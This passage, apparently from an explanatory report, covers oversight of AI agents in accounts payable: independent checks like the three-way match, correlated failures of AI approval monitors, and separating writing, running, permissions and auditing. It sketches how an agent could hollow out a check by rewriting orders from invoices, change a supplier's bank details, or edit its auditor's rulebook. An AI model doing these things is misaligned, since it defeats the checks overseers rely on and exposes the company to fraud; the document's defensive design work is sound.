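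A fixed rule can add more than another AI reading, because it fails in different ways. Dong also tested the auditor on scientific reports alongside an ordinary program that checks whether every number in a report matches its source. The program caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data. It caught none of the 25 in which someone had put the same error in the report, the results file and the log, because the numbers still matched. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In the system Dong studied, a failed check by the program blocks the work regardless of the model's judgment, so nobody can get the work through by persuading the model.

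### The three-way match

Accountants have long applied the same idea to invoices. In a three-way match, a company pays an invoice only after comparing it with the purchase order, which states what the company ordered and at what price, and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The rule can be very simple, and it is strong because different parties produce the three documents. Someone who forges an invoice for goods the company never ordered also needs a false order and a false delivery record.

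In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that AI payment checkers can fail together when they rely on the same evidence, and that requiring agreement across different sources works better than counting votes. By that standard, three agents that all read the invoice are closer to one reviewer than to three, and adding an agent that reads the warehouse record would bring in new evidence.

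The match alone wouldn't have protected the manufacturer. If the accounts-payable agent changes the bank account listed for a real supplier, the next genuine invoice still agrees with the order and the delivery. The company needs another independent source for the account number, such as the signed contract or a call to a telephone number it already had on file.

Redesign can also make the match ineffective without removing it from the procedure. Suppose orders and invoices often disagree on price, and an agent proposes to clear the backlog by updating the order whenever the supplier's new price looks reasonable. The software would still compare three documents, but the updated order's price would come from the invoice, so comparing the two would no longer be an independent check. This is another reason to record who controls each document that a procedure relies on.

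### Dividing the duties

When agents write procedures, the duties that most need separating are writing a procedure, running it, granting the permissions it needs and auditing the results. An agent can do much of this work, but two of the duties should each have someone in charge who is human and independent of the process.

| Duty | Who could do it | What that party must not control |
|---|---|---|
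| Writing the procedure | An agent | The running of the procedure, or the instructions for its approvers and auditors |
| Running the procedure | Another agent with its own memory, or staff | The text of the procedure |
| Granting permissions | A person outside the process, with software enforcing the decision | The process's targets for speed or cost |
| Auditing | A different person, with an agent to search the records | The procedure, the permissions or the daily work |

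Separating writing from running follows the broader Clark–Wilson rule that whoever creates a procedure should not execute it. Two agents are probably enough for this, even if they have the same blind spots, because the aim is partly to keep an agent from gaining authority through its own proposal. But they need separate memories and credentials, and the writer must be able to instruct the agent that runs the procedure only through an approved text. Jing's system divides roles similarly for individual commands.

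The writer must also have no say in how others check its work. Dong found that adding one sentence to the AI auditor's rulebook, telling it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the number of defective programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. A writer that could edit the rulebook could presumably do as much harm by deleting such a sentence. The company should also keep some of its test cases hidden from the writer, as Vaid recommends for code.

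A separate human should approve any grant of permissions, including any redesign that widens an agent's authority without adding an entry to a permission list. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught far more planted dangerous commands than paid testers did, but it was poor at judging how much a user had allowed. Granting authority depends mostly on what the company is willing to allow, which can't be determined from the records.

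People aren't automatically independent either, as Knight and Leveson's programmers showed. A finance manager and an auditor who both read the same agent's summary may make the same mistake. A person adds most by using evidence the agents don't have, such as by asking the clerk what happens during the three-day wait. A company can also hold a person responsible for carelessly granting authority.

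Auditing also needs a human, who should not be the person who granted the permissions, because the audit covers those grants. An agent, preferably running on a different model from the agents it audits, can search all 4,000 invoices a month for patterns that no person would have time to find. The human auditor should decide what to look for, receive the results directly, and choose some cases to check by hand, since an agent choosing them could leave out the bad ones.

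This needn't take long if the auditor samples only suppliers whose accounts changed during the quarter. The auditor can compare a list of those suppliers with bank statements, which show where the money went. If one in ten of the changes were false, telephoning 29 suppliers chosen at random from the list would give the auditor a 95% chance of finding at least one false change.
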